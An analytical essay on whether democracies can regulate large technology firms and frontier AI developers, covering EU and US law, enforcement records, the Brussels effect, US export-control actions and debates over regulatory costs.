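# Can democracies regulate frontier AI and large technology firms?

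## What is being regulated, by which laws, and how to tell whether it works

Democratic governments regulate technology companies through data protection law, competition law, consumer protection law and, most recently, statutes written for artificial intelligence. These companies are among the richest in the world and sell much the same services in nearly every country, and most of the largest are based in the United States. Regulators have fined them billions of euros, but people who have followed the subject for years still disagree about whether the companies obey the law. Some of that disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because people use "regulate" to mean different things.

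### The companies

A large technology firm is a company such as Alphabet (the owner of Google), Amazon, Apple, Meta or Microsoft, whose services reach hundreds of millions of people. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition statute of 2022, applies to a similar category, "gatekeepers", which are platform companies that other businesses have to go through to reach their customers. By April 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, had designated seven gatekeepers for 23 services, according to its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026): the five companies above, the travel site Booking, and ByteDance, which owns TikTok. Designation depends on turnover and user numbers. The Commission denies that the act targets American companies, and points out that it did not designate Microsoft's search engine Bing or Apple's iMessage after the companies produced evidence that these services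 were not gateways.

A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable models of the day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Frontier developers and large technology firms overlap, most obviously because Alphabet owns Google DeepMind. A frontier developer can also grow into a mass platform. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission placed OpenAI's ChatGPT under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's statute on online platforms and search engines. The threshold for that tier is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI must meet its duties by January 2027, according to the press notice *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. ChatGPT's search function alone had 159.1 million users, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in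 *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. They read the decision as confirmation that the act can cover kinds of service that did not exist when legislators drafted it.

Large technology firms and frontier AI developers still pose different problems for regulators. A regulator can study a social network that has run for fifteen years, but a frontier developer may replace its best model within months, and some of the harms lawmakers fear from such models have no past cases to study.

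### Why privacy is the longest test

The laws written for AI are too new to have much of a record. The Commission's powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine their makers date only from 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. Gatekeepers, by contrast, have had to meet the main duties of the Digital Markets Act since March 2024, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, has applied since May 2018. Earlier rules for personal data were already three decades old when the political scientists Bach and Newman (2005) wrote *Even Giants Need a Club*.

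Privacy law has therefore had time to produce complaints, investigations, fines, court appeals and redesigned products, often involving the same companies that now build or finance frontier AI. It is also a demanding test of regulation, because the advertising businesses of Google and Meta depend on personal data. It is still an imperfect guide to AI, because people whose data is misused can complain, as thousands have, but there may be no one to complain about a dangerous capability inside an unreleased model.

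### The main laws

The EU has passed statutes that apply across the bloc. The United States has no general federal privacy law and no federal statute for frontier AI, so it relies on an old consumer-protection act, the states, and existing presidential powers.

| Law | What it does | Who applies it |
|---|---|---|
| **European Union** | | |
| GDPR | Limits what organisations may do with personal data and gives people rights over it | National data protection regulators |
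| Digital Markets Act | Bans listed practices by which gatekeepers favour themselves or shut out rivals | European Commission |
| Digital Services Act | Makes the largest platforms and search engines assess and reduce the risks of their services | European Commission, with national regulators for smaller services |
| AI Act | Sets duties for AI systems and general-purpose models, with extra ones for the most capable models | AI Office of the Commission for general-purpose models; mostly national authorities for other systems |
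| **United States** | | |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | Bans unfair or deceptive business practices, broken privacy promises among them | Federal Trade Commission |
| State privacy laws | Give residents of some states rights over the data that companies hold on them | Mainly state attorneys general |
| State frontier AI laws | Make frontier developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | State authorities |
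| Executive orders | Direct federal agencies in using powers they already have | The president, through the agencies |
| Export controls | Require a licence to send listed technology abroad | Mainly the Commerce Department |

The two halves of the table differ in timing as well as in number. Howell (2026) observes in *The EU’s Marking of Its Own Digital Markets Act Homework Found Wanting* that, in competition policy, the United States steps in after someone has demonstrated harm, whereas the EU bans certain practices in advance, even when they would do no harm. American regulators therefore have to prove more when they bring a case, while European regulators have to have guessed correctly, years earlier, which practices to ban.

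### Regulatory capacity

A statute has no effect until somebody applies it. Bach and Newman call the ability to do so regulatory capacity, which they define as a jurisdiction's ability to "formulate, monitor, and enforce" rules for its own market. They wanted to explain why some states get other states to adopt their rules. They argued that institutions have to activate the latent power of a large market, whereas earlier scholars had put the influence down to market size. The definition also suits the regulation of companies, since a company deciding whether to comply considers much the same things as a foreign government would, namely whether the regulator will find out and what it can do to them.

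To write a rule, a state needs staff who understand the business well enough to identify what is wrong with it, and the political means to turn their findings into law. This process is slow even when it goes well. The Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act in December 2020 after work by an expert group, and more than three years passed before the first gatekeepers had to comply. The work also continues after the statute passes. For complicated duties, the Commission opens "specification" proceedings to spell out what a particular company must build. It had opened four by April 2026 and finished two.

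Monitoring means finding out what companies actually do. *Achieving Regulatory Excellence* (Coglianese, 2016) describes two older models. The US Food and Drug Administration approves a new drug only after finding it safe and effective, so the company has to prove its case. Britain's Drinking Water Inspectorate tests the water and inspects the suppliers, so the inspectors have to find any problems themselves. Technology law borrows from both and relies heavily on documents that the companies write. Gatekeepers publish yearly compliance reports and defend them at public workshops. ChatGPT's search service will have to undergo independent audits and open data to outside scrutiny. Stan notes that under the AI Act, a company can be fined just for refusing a request for information. This provision is sensible because the maker of an AI model otherwise has to show outsiders very little.

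Enforcement requires the legal power to impose serious penalties and the readiness to use it. Under the Digital Markets Act, a company risks fines of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide yearly turnover, or 20 per cent for repeat offences, and periodic penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. The fines so far have been far smaller, at €500 million for Apple and €200 million for Meta in 2025 (Euronews, 2026). Bach and Newman regard exclusion from the market as the most straightforward penalty. They also point out that a company multiplies the size of a penalty by the chance of suffering it. For example, a company with a turnover of €300 billion faces a maximum fine of €30 billion. If it puts the chance of paying that fine at one in a hundred, the expected cost is €300 million, and a forbidden practice that earns more than that is worth keeping.

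Three ingredients go into capacity on their account: expertise; coherence, meaning that one body has clear authority and no rival agency pulls the other way; and the statutory power to punish. They multiply these where one might expect them to add:

capacity = expertise × coherence × sanctioning power

They attach no numbers to this, but invented ones can illustrate the effect. If one regulator scores 6 out of 10 for each of expertise, coherence and sanctions, and another scores 8, 8 and 3, the second has the higher total, 19 against 18, but the lower product, 192 against 216. A regulator with no power to punish anyone has a product of zero, however expert its staff and clear its mandate.

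### What counts as working

Whether regulation works is a separate question from what a regulator has the capacity to do. The most useful yardstick comes from the legal scholar Cary Coglianese. *To Make Regulation Work, Build Better Compliance* (2023) describes effective regulation as three steps: the government adopts and enforces rules, companies change their behaviour, and that change improves an outcome, such as the number of bank failures or workplace accidents. One can look for evidence at each step, but success at one does not establish success at the next.

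Most public argument stays at the first level, where the numbers are easy to get. In *Building Better Compliance*, the longer article behind that essay, Coglianese calls this "bean counting". A year without enforcement actions could mean that every company obeyed the law, or that none did and nobody was checking.

Ireland's privacy fines show why fine totals are a poor measure of whether regulation works. Ireland's regulator leads on many of the largest GDPR cases because so many American companies have their EU headquarters there. By September 2026 it had imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million, according to The Irish Times in *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Companies owe nothing until a court confirms a fine, so the amount imposed greatly overstates what they have lost. The amount collected can understate the effect of regulation, because a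 company may change its data practices while it is still contesting a fine. Google may be an example. In September 2026 the regulator fined it more than €400 million over complaints dating back as far as 2018, but Google had already made several changes to how it processes user data, according to The Irish Times in *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026). The complaints may not have caused those changes, since Google could have had other reasons to change its products over eight years.

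At the second level, the evidence is a change in how a product works. The European Commission lists a fair number of such changes under the Digital Markets Act. Phones now offer a choice of browsers, other messaging services can connect with WhatsApp, and users can refuse to let a gatekeeper combine their data across its services, as a significant share do. Of the seven non-compliance investigations the Commission had opened by April 2026, two ended in fines and four were still running. The seventh, into Apple, closed with no finding against the company because it had changed its product. That may be the best result of the seven, but it would be missed by counting only fines.

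Regulated businesses do not always obey like this. Coglianese cites estimates that between 35 and 60 per cent of them break various American environmental rules, even after decades of inspections.

At the third level, the question is whether the harm shrank. The clearest example comes from outside technology. Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, three scholars of environmental regulation, tracked pollution from a set of firms and found that certain contaminated discharges had fallen by 80 to 90 per cent. They also compared possible causes. According to *Building Better Compliance*, pressure from neighbours and campaigners had some effect, but the steepest falls came in response to regulation. Such comparisons matter because a harm can shrink for other reasons. American air has become much cleaner over fifty years, but Coglianese does not credit regulation with all of the improvement, because many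 polluting industries moved overseas in the same period. A harm can also grow even when a good rule is slowing its growth.

Nobody has an equally clean measure for technology law, partly because people disagree about what the harm is. Coglianese (2023) argues in *Evaluating Regulatory Performance* that the best indicators nearly always measure the ultimate problem a rule was meant to solve. If the ultimate problem with data collection is that companies use people's data without their agreement, then a company that stops has removed the harm by complying, and the second and third levels are the same. If the problem is manipulation, discrimination or leaked secrets, someone has to measure those separately. Small browser makers have reported a surge in users since the choice screens arrived, but that is weak evidence that Google and Apple have lost their hold on the browser market. Frontier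 AI laws are even harder to evaluate because some of them aim to prevent rare catastrophes, and a few years without one could be the result of good rules, luck, or models that were never dangerous enough to cause one.

It also matters who evaluates a law. The Commission reviewed its own law and found it fit for purpose. Howell objects that it considered benefits, ignored costs, and took no evidence from the gatekeepers. The last objection seems inconsistent with the review, which draws on the gatekeepers' compliance reports and mentions their complaints about cost. But Howell is right on the main point. The Commission acknowledges that compliance costs money and that some users face extra friction, but it does not compare a figure for these drawbacks with a figure for the gains. Coglianese's method requires an evaluator to trace unintended effects as well as intended ones, so the third level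 should include effects such as a delayed product or a lost rival.

### Compelling a firm and governing it by law

Whether democracies can regulate these companies involves two questions. The first is whether a state can make a company do something it doesn't want to do. The second is whether the state does this under public law. That requires a published rule that a legislature made or authorised and that applies to every company in the same position. It also requires that courts can strike down the decision and that voters can remove the people responsible for it.

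The answers to these questions can differ. An official might telephone a company and threaten its government contracts unless it withdraws a product. The company may comply by the afternoon. This is faster compulsion than anything achieved under the GDPR, but rivals have no text to consult and judges have no decision to review. The Irish fines are nearly the opposite case. The rule is public, the regulator gives reasons, a court checks the result, and years pass before a company pays anything. Some of that delay comes from judicial review, and a government that abolished such review would collect more fines but be less bound by law.

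*Building Better Compliance* observes that federal enforcement in the United States rises and falls from one administration to the next. These swings are unlikely to match changes in corporate misconduct. Democratic control is supposed to let voters choose a tougher or gentler regulator, but it also lets a company with good lawyers wait for a more lenient administration.

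## Two views that democratic states have the power to regulate

Some writers believe that democratic governments already have the power they need over large technology firms and frontier developers. Those who write about Europe tend to attribute this power to the market, because a company that wants European customers has to accept European rules. Those who write about the United States tend to attribute it to the executive branch, which can cut a company off from chips, contracts and customers. They complain that it does so without published rules and with little risk that a court will correct it.

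### The market-access view

In the best-known version of this view, the legal scholar Anu Bradford (2012) argued in *The Brussels Effect* that the EU can set rules for much of world commerce without treaties or the cooperation of other governments. Bradford reasoned that few global companies can afford to give up the EU's consumers, so most comply with EU law. Many then find it cheaper to sell the same compliant product everywhere than to maintain a laxer one for the rest of the world.

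This does not happen with every rule. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gives five conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. The market is so large that companies cannot sensibly avoid it.
2. The state has regulatory capacity, in much the sense that Bach and Newman give the term.
3. Its politicians want strict standards. The United States meets the first two conditions, but from the early 1990s it mostly lacked this will.
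4. The rules apply to something that cannot move away. Investors can take their money out of a country with burdensome rules, but a social network cannot move its French users to Texas.
5. The product is costly to split by region.

The fifth condition best explains why only some rules spread to other countries. A global merger cannot go ahead in only some countries, so one strict competition authority can hold up the whole deal. Engineers who have built privacy protections deep into a product may struggle to remove them just for American users. Some companies could offer different versions in different countries but would rather not tell customers outside Europe that their privacy matters less than a European's.

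Bradford uses the term "de facto Brussels effect" for companies applying EU rules to customers outside the EU. The de jure effect is when other governments write similar rules into their own law. They often do this because EU law is detailed and available in many languages, and because the EU offers help in applying it. Companies that already comply worldwide may also lobby for such laws, so that local rivals bear the same costs. That route is less well established. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, knew of only one EU regulation, on environmental management, for which anyone had demonstrated it. The distinction between the two effects matters to people outside Europe because they can enforce a national law, but a company that adopts EU rules by choice can drop them in a software update.

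Siegmann and Anderljung also turn the fifth condition into a comparison of profits. In simplified form, a company adopts one global standard when:

extra cost of complying abroad + revenue lost abroad < cost of keeping two versions

A hypothetical company sells software for screening job applicants (all figures here are invented). Its European business earns €50 million a year before compliance, and complying with a new EU rule costs €20 million a year, so it stays in that market. It then has to decide what to sell everywhere else. Applying the EU standard abroad would cost €9 million a year, made up of €4 million in extra checks and €5 million in lost business from customers who prefer the unrestricted version. Keeping two versions would cost €12 million a year, mostly for duplicate engineering and testing. The company therefore adopts the EU standard worldwide and saves €3 million a year.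 The €20 million doesn't affect this second decision because the company pays it either way.

If the rule only requires a notice telling applicants that a machine will read their CV, the company can show it to European visitors alone for perhaps €50,000 a year, and will do so if showing it elsewhere would cost more than that. A company will also split its product if a rule threatens its main source of income. An advertising business that would lose €2 billion a year by extending a European limit on tracking to other markets can afford a great deal of duplicate engineering. For similar reasons, Siegmann and Anderljung doubted that companies would voluntarily apply much of the Digital Markets Act or Digital Services Act outside Europe.

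A company that builds a separate European version of its product has still obeyed European law. If the question is only whether the EU can regulate companies within its own market, the market-access view can therefore be right even if EU rules do not spread worldwide. Their spread matters much more to a small democracy that hopes to benefit from rules it could not impose alone.

### A forecast for the AI Act

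Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, two years before the AI Act became law, and based it on the Commission's 2021 draft. They expected the rules to spread beyond the EU most where compliance meant changing a system early in its development, because maintaining two versions from that point on is expensive.

| Part of the draft act | Would companies apply it outside the EU? | Reason for the forecast |
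|---|---|---|
| AI in medical devices | Likely | Makers usually sell one product worldwide, and a change can mean repeating costly studies |
| General-purpose models | Likely for some | If compliance affects training, a developer would have to train two models |
| Hiring and worker-management software | Plausible, with doubts | Depends on whether buyers elsewhere see compliance as a mark of quality |
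| Duties on risk management, documentation, accuracy and security | Fairly likely | Much of the cost is fixed, and foreign customers may welcome the results |
| Notices that a user is dealing with AI | Modest chance | Cheap to extend, but also cheap to confine to Europe |
| Credit scoring and most government uses | Unlikely | Suppliers already work country by country |
| Bans on particular uses | Unlikely | A company can simply keep the banned product out of the EU |

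They also thought other governments would probably copy parts of the act. They expected China to do so more readily than the US federal government, and thought California was the more likely candidate within the US.

The main part of this forecast is still untested, because the duties on "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software and medical devices, do not apply yet. A law postponing them took effect in July 2026, six days before they were due to start, according to the Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about*. The duties now start in December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and in August 2028 for AI that serves as a safety component in other products (Verfassungsblog, 2026).

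The evidence so far concerns what companies write in their policies. *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules from Washington to Tokyo* (Hajdari, 2026) reports on a Thomson Reuters Foundation study of 2,973 companies. Only 13 per cent had a formal AI governance framework, and 53 per cent of those, or about 205 companies, cited the AI Act in their governance disclosures. Of the companies that cited it, 47 per cent had headquarters outside the EU, which the foundation took as evidence of a Brussels effect. But that is only about 96 companies, or 3 per cent of the sample, and many of them probably sell in Europe and have to comply there anyway. Citing the act is also weak evidence that a company has changed how its products work outside the EU.

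Other evidence is less encouraging. The act already requires makers of general-purpose models to publish summaries of their training data, and because a public summary can be read anywhere, this duty should spread at no extra cost. Yet the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* assessed 39 summaries in August 2026, counted another 20 missing and found only one from a Chinese company. Even The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in favour of the Brussels effect, concedes that some American companies have redesigned only their European services.

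The market-access view depends on companies staying in the EU and selling their best products there. Siegmann and Anderljung put the EU's share of world AI spending at between 5 and 20 per cent, so a company that left would give up a lot but keep most of its market. The view also depends on enforcement, because EU rules will not spread abroad if companies can ignore them in Europe.

The Brussels effect also depends on the EU continuing to want strict rules. CEPA's *Is the Brussels Effect Fading?* warns that American pressure could push the EU to weaken its digital laws further. Bradford herself listed a loss of political will among the things that could end the effect, as well as Europe's shrinking share of the world economy and technology that makes it easier to sell different versions of a product in different countries. She expected the EU's influence to outlast its economic weight, because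 other powers would need a long time to build similar institutions. Kamath and Teevan, in *Beyond the ‘Brussels effect’*, are less confident that Europe can maintain its influence alone, and want it to develop standards jointly with countries such as India, Brazil and Japan.

### The executive-power view

A frontier developer needs advanced chips, skilled engineers (many of them foreign) and customers around the world. It may also want government contracts. The US government can interfere with all of these, often under laws that Congress wrote for other purposes.

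Export control is the fastest of these powers. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement by sending a company a letter, without the public consultation that usually precedes a federal rule. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. In June 2026 it used export controls against Anthropic, and within hours the company temporarily withdrew its two most powerful models from all users.

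A government can also do a lot of damage by delaying a model's release. Dean Ball, a policy writer quoted in Willison (2026), argues that developers depend on the few months after a release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. A six-week delay could therefore cost a developer much of what the model would ever earn, even without a formal ban. Two weeks after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the launch of its new model at the government's request.

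Most of the writers who describe these powers want the government to have some of them. They object that nobody outside the administration can tell when or why it will use them. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a "voluntary" scheme for testing frontier models before release, and stated that it created no licensing requirement. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), also by Ball, calls the result a de facto involuntary licensing regime. That description seems fair, because a company that needs official approval to release a model is subject to licensing in practice, whether or not a statute uses the word.

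Ball helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and says he is inclined to sympathise with the administration's decisions, but he found this one perplexing. In Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking*, he compares frontier developers with drug companies. The Food and Drug Administration can reject a drug only for reasons that its statute allows. It must explain the decision in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then to the courts. AI developers have no such protection. Ball wants Congress to pass a law that puts "real guardrails on both industry and government".

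Ball also thinks politicians are fairly good at deciding what is unfair, such as a company secretly giving some users worse answers, but much worse at judging the danger of a particular jailbreak (a trick for getting a model past its safeguards). He would leave such technical questions to expert private bodies under public supervision. Ball has a stake in the outcome, since he announced in June 2026 that he was joining OpenAI (The Cognitive Revolution, *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*).

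Adam Conner reaches a similar conclusion from the left. In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, he accepts that a president may need to stop a dangerous model, and even that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, but he objects to one person having this power in secret. The June scheme gives "trusted partners" early access to new models, so an administration could in theory choose the Republican National Committee as a partner and exclude the Democratic one just before an election. It could also approve one company's model and hold back a competitor's because the president's family had invested in the first. Conner has no evidence that either has happened, but without published criteria, outsiders would find it hard to tell. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to compulsory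 disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) noted that the administration had still not released its framework by October.

J. Benton Heath is more suspicious of the companies. In Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, which appeared days before the action against Anthropic, he describes governing by controlling access to things others need. Officials can then reward allies, punish enemies and set rules without going through a legislature. Under the June order, the National Security Agency uses a classified process to decide which models the scheme covers. The order does not define "trusted partner" or specify how long a model may be limited to such partners. Heath thinks leading developers might welcome this, because a company confident of its access to the White House can help write the rules and keep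 smaller rivals out.

A developer that delays a launch at the government's request may be giving in to a threat, or it may be accepting a small setback in exchange for a protected position. Outsiders cannot easily tell which, and this complicates the claim that the state is in charge. The action against Anthropic is better evidence of compulsion, because the company publicly disputed the government's reasons and still lost its best products.

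On the free-market right, Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, warned in May against any official vetting before release. Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, points to China, where regulators first asked companies to register their algorithms and later withheld approval from AI models that did not fit official ideology. An American government might likewise begin by asking about safeguards against cyberattacks and later ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel would keep the testing that developers already do voluntarily with the Commerce Department, which requires no new law. The events of June weaken the case for this remedy. Testing is voluntary only if a company can safely refuse it, which is hard to believe when the same department can take its products off the market. Conner and Ball have the better answer, because a statute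 could limit the powers the government already has.

These writers disagree about much else, so their agreement that the power exists and lacks proper checks is hard to dismiss as partisan. But the executive-power view also depends on claims they do not settle, such as that the government's legal authority would survive a challenge. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* asks whether a company exports anything when a person abroad sends a prompt to a model and gets a reply. Rozenshtein finds the legal basis plausible but notes that export controls have not traditionally covered foreign use of software running on American servers. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to such use, which suggests that many members thought the existing law fell short. Anthropic still complied before any court had ruled, so a government may be able to stop a company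 even if it turns out to lack the legal authority.

Another claim is that the government can regulate the models that matter. This is fairly easy when a model runs on an American company's own servers. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that open-weight models are harder to regulate because developers lose control of them once the trained parameters are public, and that export controls then work only at certain chokepoints. Thorlin (2026) adds in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that recent Supreme Court rulings leave the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading, although they think the United States could regulate it better at home without stifling competition.

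Most democracies could not do what the United States did in June, because they cannot command the leading frontier developers. When it acted, allied governments that had been using Anthropic's models to find weaknesses in critical computer systems lost access along with everyone else, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, responded that a country dependent on foreign technology can be "unplugged overnight".

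## Two views that regulation fails or does more harm than good

A government may have power over a company and still regulate it badly. Two groups of critics expect this to be the usual result. On the outmatched-regulator view, companies move too fast, know too much and have too much political influence for democratic regulators to control them, so the rules have little effect. On the cost-of-regulation view, the rules have a large effect, but the harm they do to innovation and competition outweighs the protection they provide.

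### The outmatched-regulator view

The oldest part of this view is that law lags behind technology. The legal scholar Gary Marchant (2011) argued in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that technology was accelerating while the law, if anything, was slowing down. Legislatures were often gridlocked, agencies struggled to revise old rules, and courts took years. As a result, obsolete rules govern some technologies and no meaningful rules govern others. Marchant and others call this the pacing problem.

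In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), Marchant gives the example of nanotechnology. Around 2006 he took part in discussions where some people insisted that only binding law could govern it. Fifteen years later, the United States still had no binding law specific to nanotechnology. Marchant therefore favours "soft law", such as codes of conduct and private standards. It is quicker to write and revise, but courts cannot enforce it directly. When he and a colleague examined 634 soft-law programmes for AI, however, they found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that they delivered what they promised. He also concedes that it is harder to get companies to follow guidelines that hurt their profits.

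The pacing problem looks worse for frontier AI. A developer that replaces its best model every six months would have gone through six models between the proposal for the Digital Markets Act and the first day gatekeepers had to comply. In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was then running another AI company, predicted that models would have "advanced beyond recognition" before the AI Act applied in full. They expected full application in 2026, but that date proved too early for many of the Act's duties. But some laws adapt to new technology better than others. The Commission, for example, applied the Digital Services Act to ChatGPT.

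Even a regulator that kept pace with the technology would know less about it than the companies do. Bremmer and Suleyman write that frontier developers "alone understand (most of) what they are creating". Officials drafting a rule therefore have to ask companies what is technically possible. When they monitor compliance, they mostly see the results of tests that the company chose to run, and if they bring a case, the company can dispute their account of how its own system works. Governments that need companies' expertise can also end up giving them a say in the rules. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, points out that the American and British AI safety institutes developed many of their testing standards with companies such as Scale AI and Anthropic.

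Bremmer and Suleyman would make developers prove their systems are safe, as drug companies must, which suggests they don't think the knowledge gap rules out effective regulation. But a regulator would still need staff who can judge whether the proof is sound.

A government may also recognise a problem and decide not to act. Bradford (2026), whose earlier work is the basis of the market-access view, observes that governments now look to technology companies for economic growth and for help protecting their geopolitical interests. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, Bremmer lists cloud systems, cybersecurity platforms, data centres and satellites among the infrastructure that states depend on. His main example is Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which kept Ukraine online after the Russian invasion of 2022. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, later refused to extend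 coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships, and according to Bremmer even the Pentagon could not change his mind. A government that depends on SpaceX as Ukraine does is unlikely to open a privacy investigation into the company.

Companies also influence politicians directly. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told Congress that regulation was "essential". About fifteen months later, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest AI companies for a narrow class of advanced models. Eight Democratic members of Congress warned the state's governor that the bill could harm innovation, and he vetoed it. The AI Now Institute treats this as a victory for industry pressure. It may have been, but politicians can also oppose a bill because they believe it is bad.

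Bremmer acknowledges that governments and technology companies depend on each other. Companies can't develop frontier technology at scale without state support, and governments have recently regained some control, for example through American export bans on chips and China's crackdown on its technology sector. He now worries less that companies will escape state control than that their owners will capture the state, and he cites the nearly $300 million that Musk spent helping Donald Trump win the 2024 election. A government could then have the power to regulate any company but choose not to regulate those owned by its allies.

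Finally, companies can move their research to another country or keep a product out of a strict market. AI models also spread because anyone can copy the files. Bremmer and Suleyman note that Meta's Llama-1 model leaked within days of its debut, and that within three years of GPT-3's release, open-source teams had matched it with models less than one-sixtieth its size. They conclude that regulating AI in some countries is of little use if others leave it unregulated.

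Defenders of the market-access view can reply that a company can move its engineers but not its customers, so rules about what it can sell them still apply. This reply is stronger for privacy than for catastrophic risks. A French privacy rule protects French users even if Americans have no such rule, but a French safety rule does little to stop a dangerous model trained and released elsewhere.

Bremmer and Suleyman want technology companies to attend international summits and sign the resulting agreements alongside states. Suleyman had an obvious interest in this proposal. It is also a strange way to limit excessive corporate power, although it follows if governments cannot regulate AI without the companies' help.

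### Are democracies too slow?

Some people take the argument about speed further and worry that democracies will lose to autocracies. Lorna Enow, a public policy student at Oxford, discusses this "democracy speed gap" in *The 30-Day problem*. In January 2026 the Pentagon issued a directive to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Enow contrasts the usual democratic process of procurement rules, privacy law and legislative oversight with that of China, where the government could decide on a Monday to add a model to its surveillance system and have it running nationwide by Friday.

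Enow replies that slow procedures catch mistakes. China's Covid-tracking apps produced false positives that trapped millions of people in lockdown with no effective way to challenge the result. By contrast, the EU's long deliberations over the AI Act led it to address bias, transparency and accountability. Deliberation can also win consent. Enow argues that democratic allies share technology and data because they trust one another's systems of government. Within a country, companies and voters who have been heard have less reason to call a rule illegitimate.

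Years of deliberation on the AI Act did not produce a timetable that the EU could keep, so the Act is not the best example. Enow's other examples mostly concern how quickly governments adopt AI, not how quickly they regulate the companies that make it. The action against Anthropic in June 2026 showed that a democracy can regulate them quickly when its government acts without new legislation.

Enow suggests a compromise in which elected representatives set broad limits and expert bodies make quick technical decisions within them, subject to audit and review. That would help with the pacing problem, but the experts would still need to find out what the companies know.

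### The cost-of-regulation view

The theoretical case against regulation starts with the claim that regulators have a reason to be too cautious, because the victims of a harmful product they allowed can complain, while nobody misses a useful product that a rule prevented. Many critics blame the precautionary principle, under which a government restricts a technology before anyone has shown that it does harm. They prefer what the R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* calls "permissionless innovation", where people can try new things without asking first and the law deals with harms as they appear.

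Compliance also has fixed costs. A company needs legal advice, documentation and perhaps an audit whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose a rule costs every company at least €1 million a year (the figures are invented). A start-up with sales of €4 million would spend at least a quarter of its revenue on compliance. A company with sales of €40 billion might spend €100 million because its products are more complicated, but that is only 0.25 per cent of its revenue.

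Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president, made this argument in *The Future of European Competitiveness*, a 2024 report for the European Commission. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He concluded that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply, and that young companies may decide not to operate in the EU at all. US Vice President Vance also said, in *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), that smaller companies face "endless legal compliance costs" under the GDPR and that some find it easier to block European users.

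But Draghi and Vance want different remedies. Vance wanted other countries to follow America's light regulation, whereas much of Draghi's complaint is about fragmentation. National governments add their own requirements to EU law, a practice known as gold-plating, so a company may face 27 versions of one rule. Draghi (2025), in *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, said that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20 per cent for EU companies compared with American ones. In the European Commission's transcript of the speech, he relays companies' demand for a "radical simplification" of both the law and the national additions. A single strict rule for the whole EU would meet part of that demand.

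Draghi would also exempt small companies from rules that only large ones can follow. This would help start-ups, but it would give European companies another reason to stay small, a drawback that his own report identifies. They already have one because some duties begin once a company reaches a certain size.

Sometimes it is hard to work out what the law requires. In *Europe's Tech Strategy*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Mark Jamison (2025) describes a dispute over the Digital Services Act. The European Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get data from their platforms. TikTok answered that loosening its safeguards could break the GDPR. TikTok was under investigation and had an incentive to claim such a conflict, but the EU's data protection board had just issued 38 pages of draft guidance on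 how the two laws fit together, so the difficulty was real.

Another argument is that legislators who regulate a technology before it has settled down have to guess which of its features will matter, and companies then build around that guess even if it is wrong. Marchant agrees that legislatures often pass binding law before they understand the subject, so the pacing problem can be a reason to wait as well as to hurry. Draghi's example is the AI Act, which puts extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than a set amount of computation. He objects that some state-of-the-art models already exceed the threshold. This is a poor objection because the threshold is meant to pick out the most advanced models. He would have a better case if ordinary models also exceeded it, or if dangerous ones stayed below it.

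In 2025 Mario Draghi called the EU's AI Act "another source of uncertainty" and, as Euronews reported, wanted to pause its rules while officials assessed the drawbacks. Ten months later, the EU postponed the act's requirements for high-risk AI systems.

Critics fear that these effects together will cause a regulated bloc to fall behind its rivals. Draghi reports that 61 per cent of global funding for AI start-ups goes to American companies, 17 per cent to Chinese ones and 6 per cent to those in the EU. Of the 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. Jamison urges Europe to "build, not bind", and notes that 20 of the world's 25 most valuable companies are American and only one is European.

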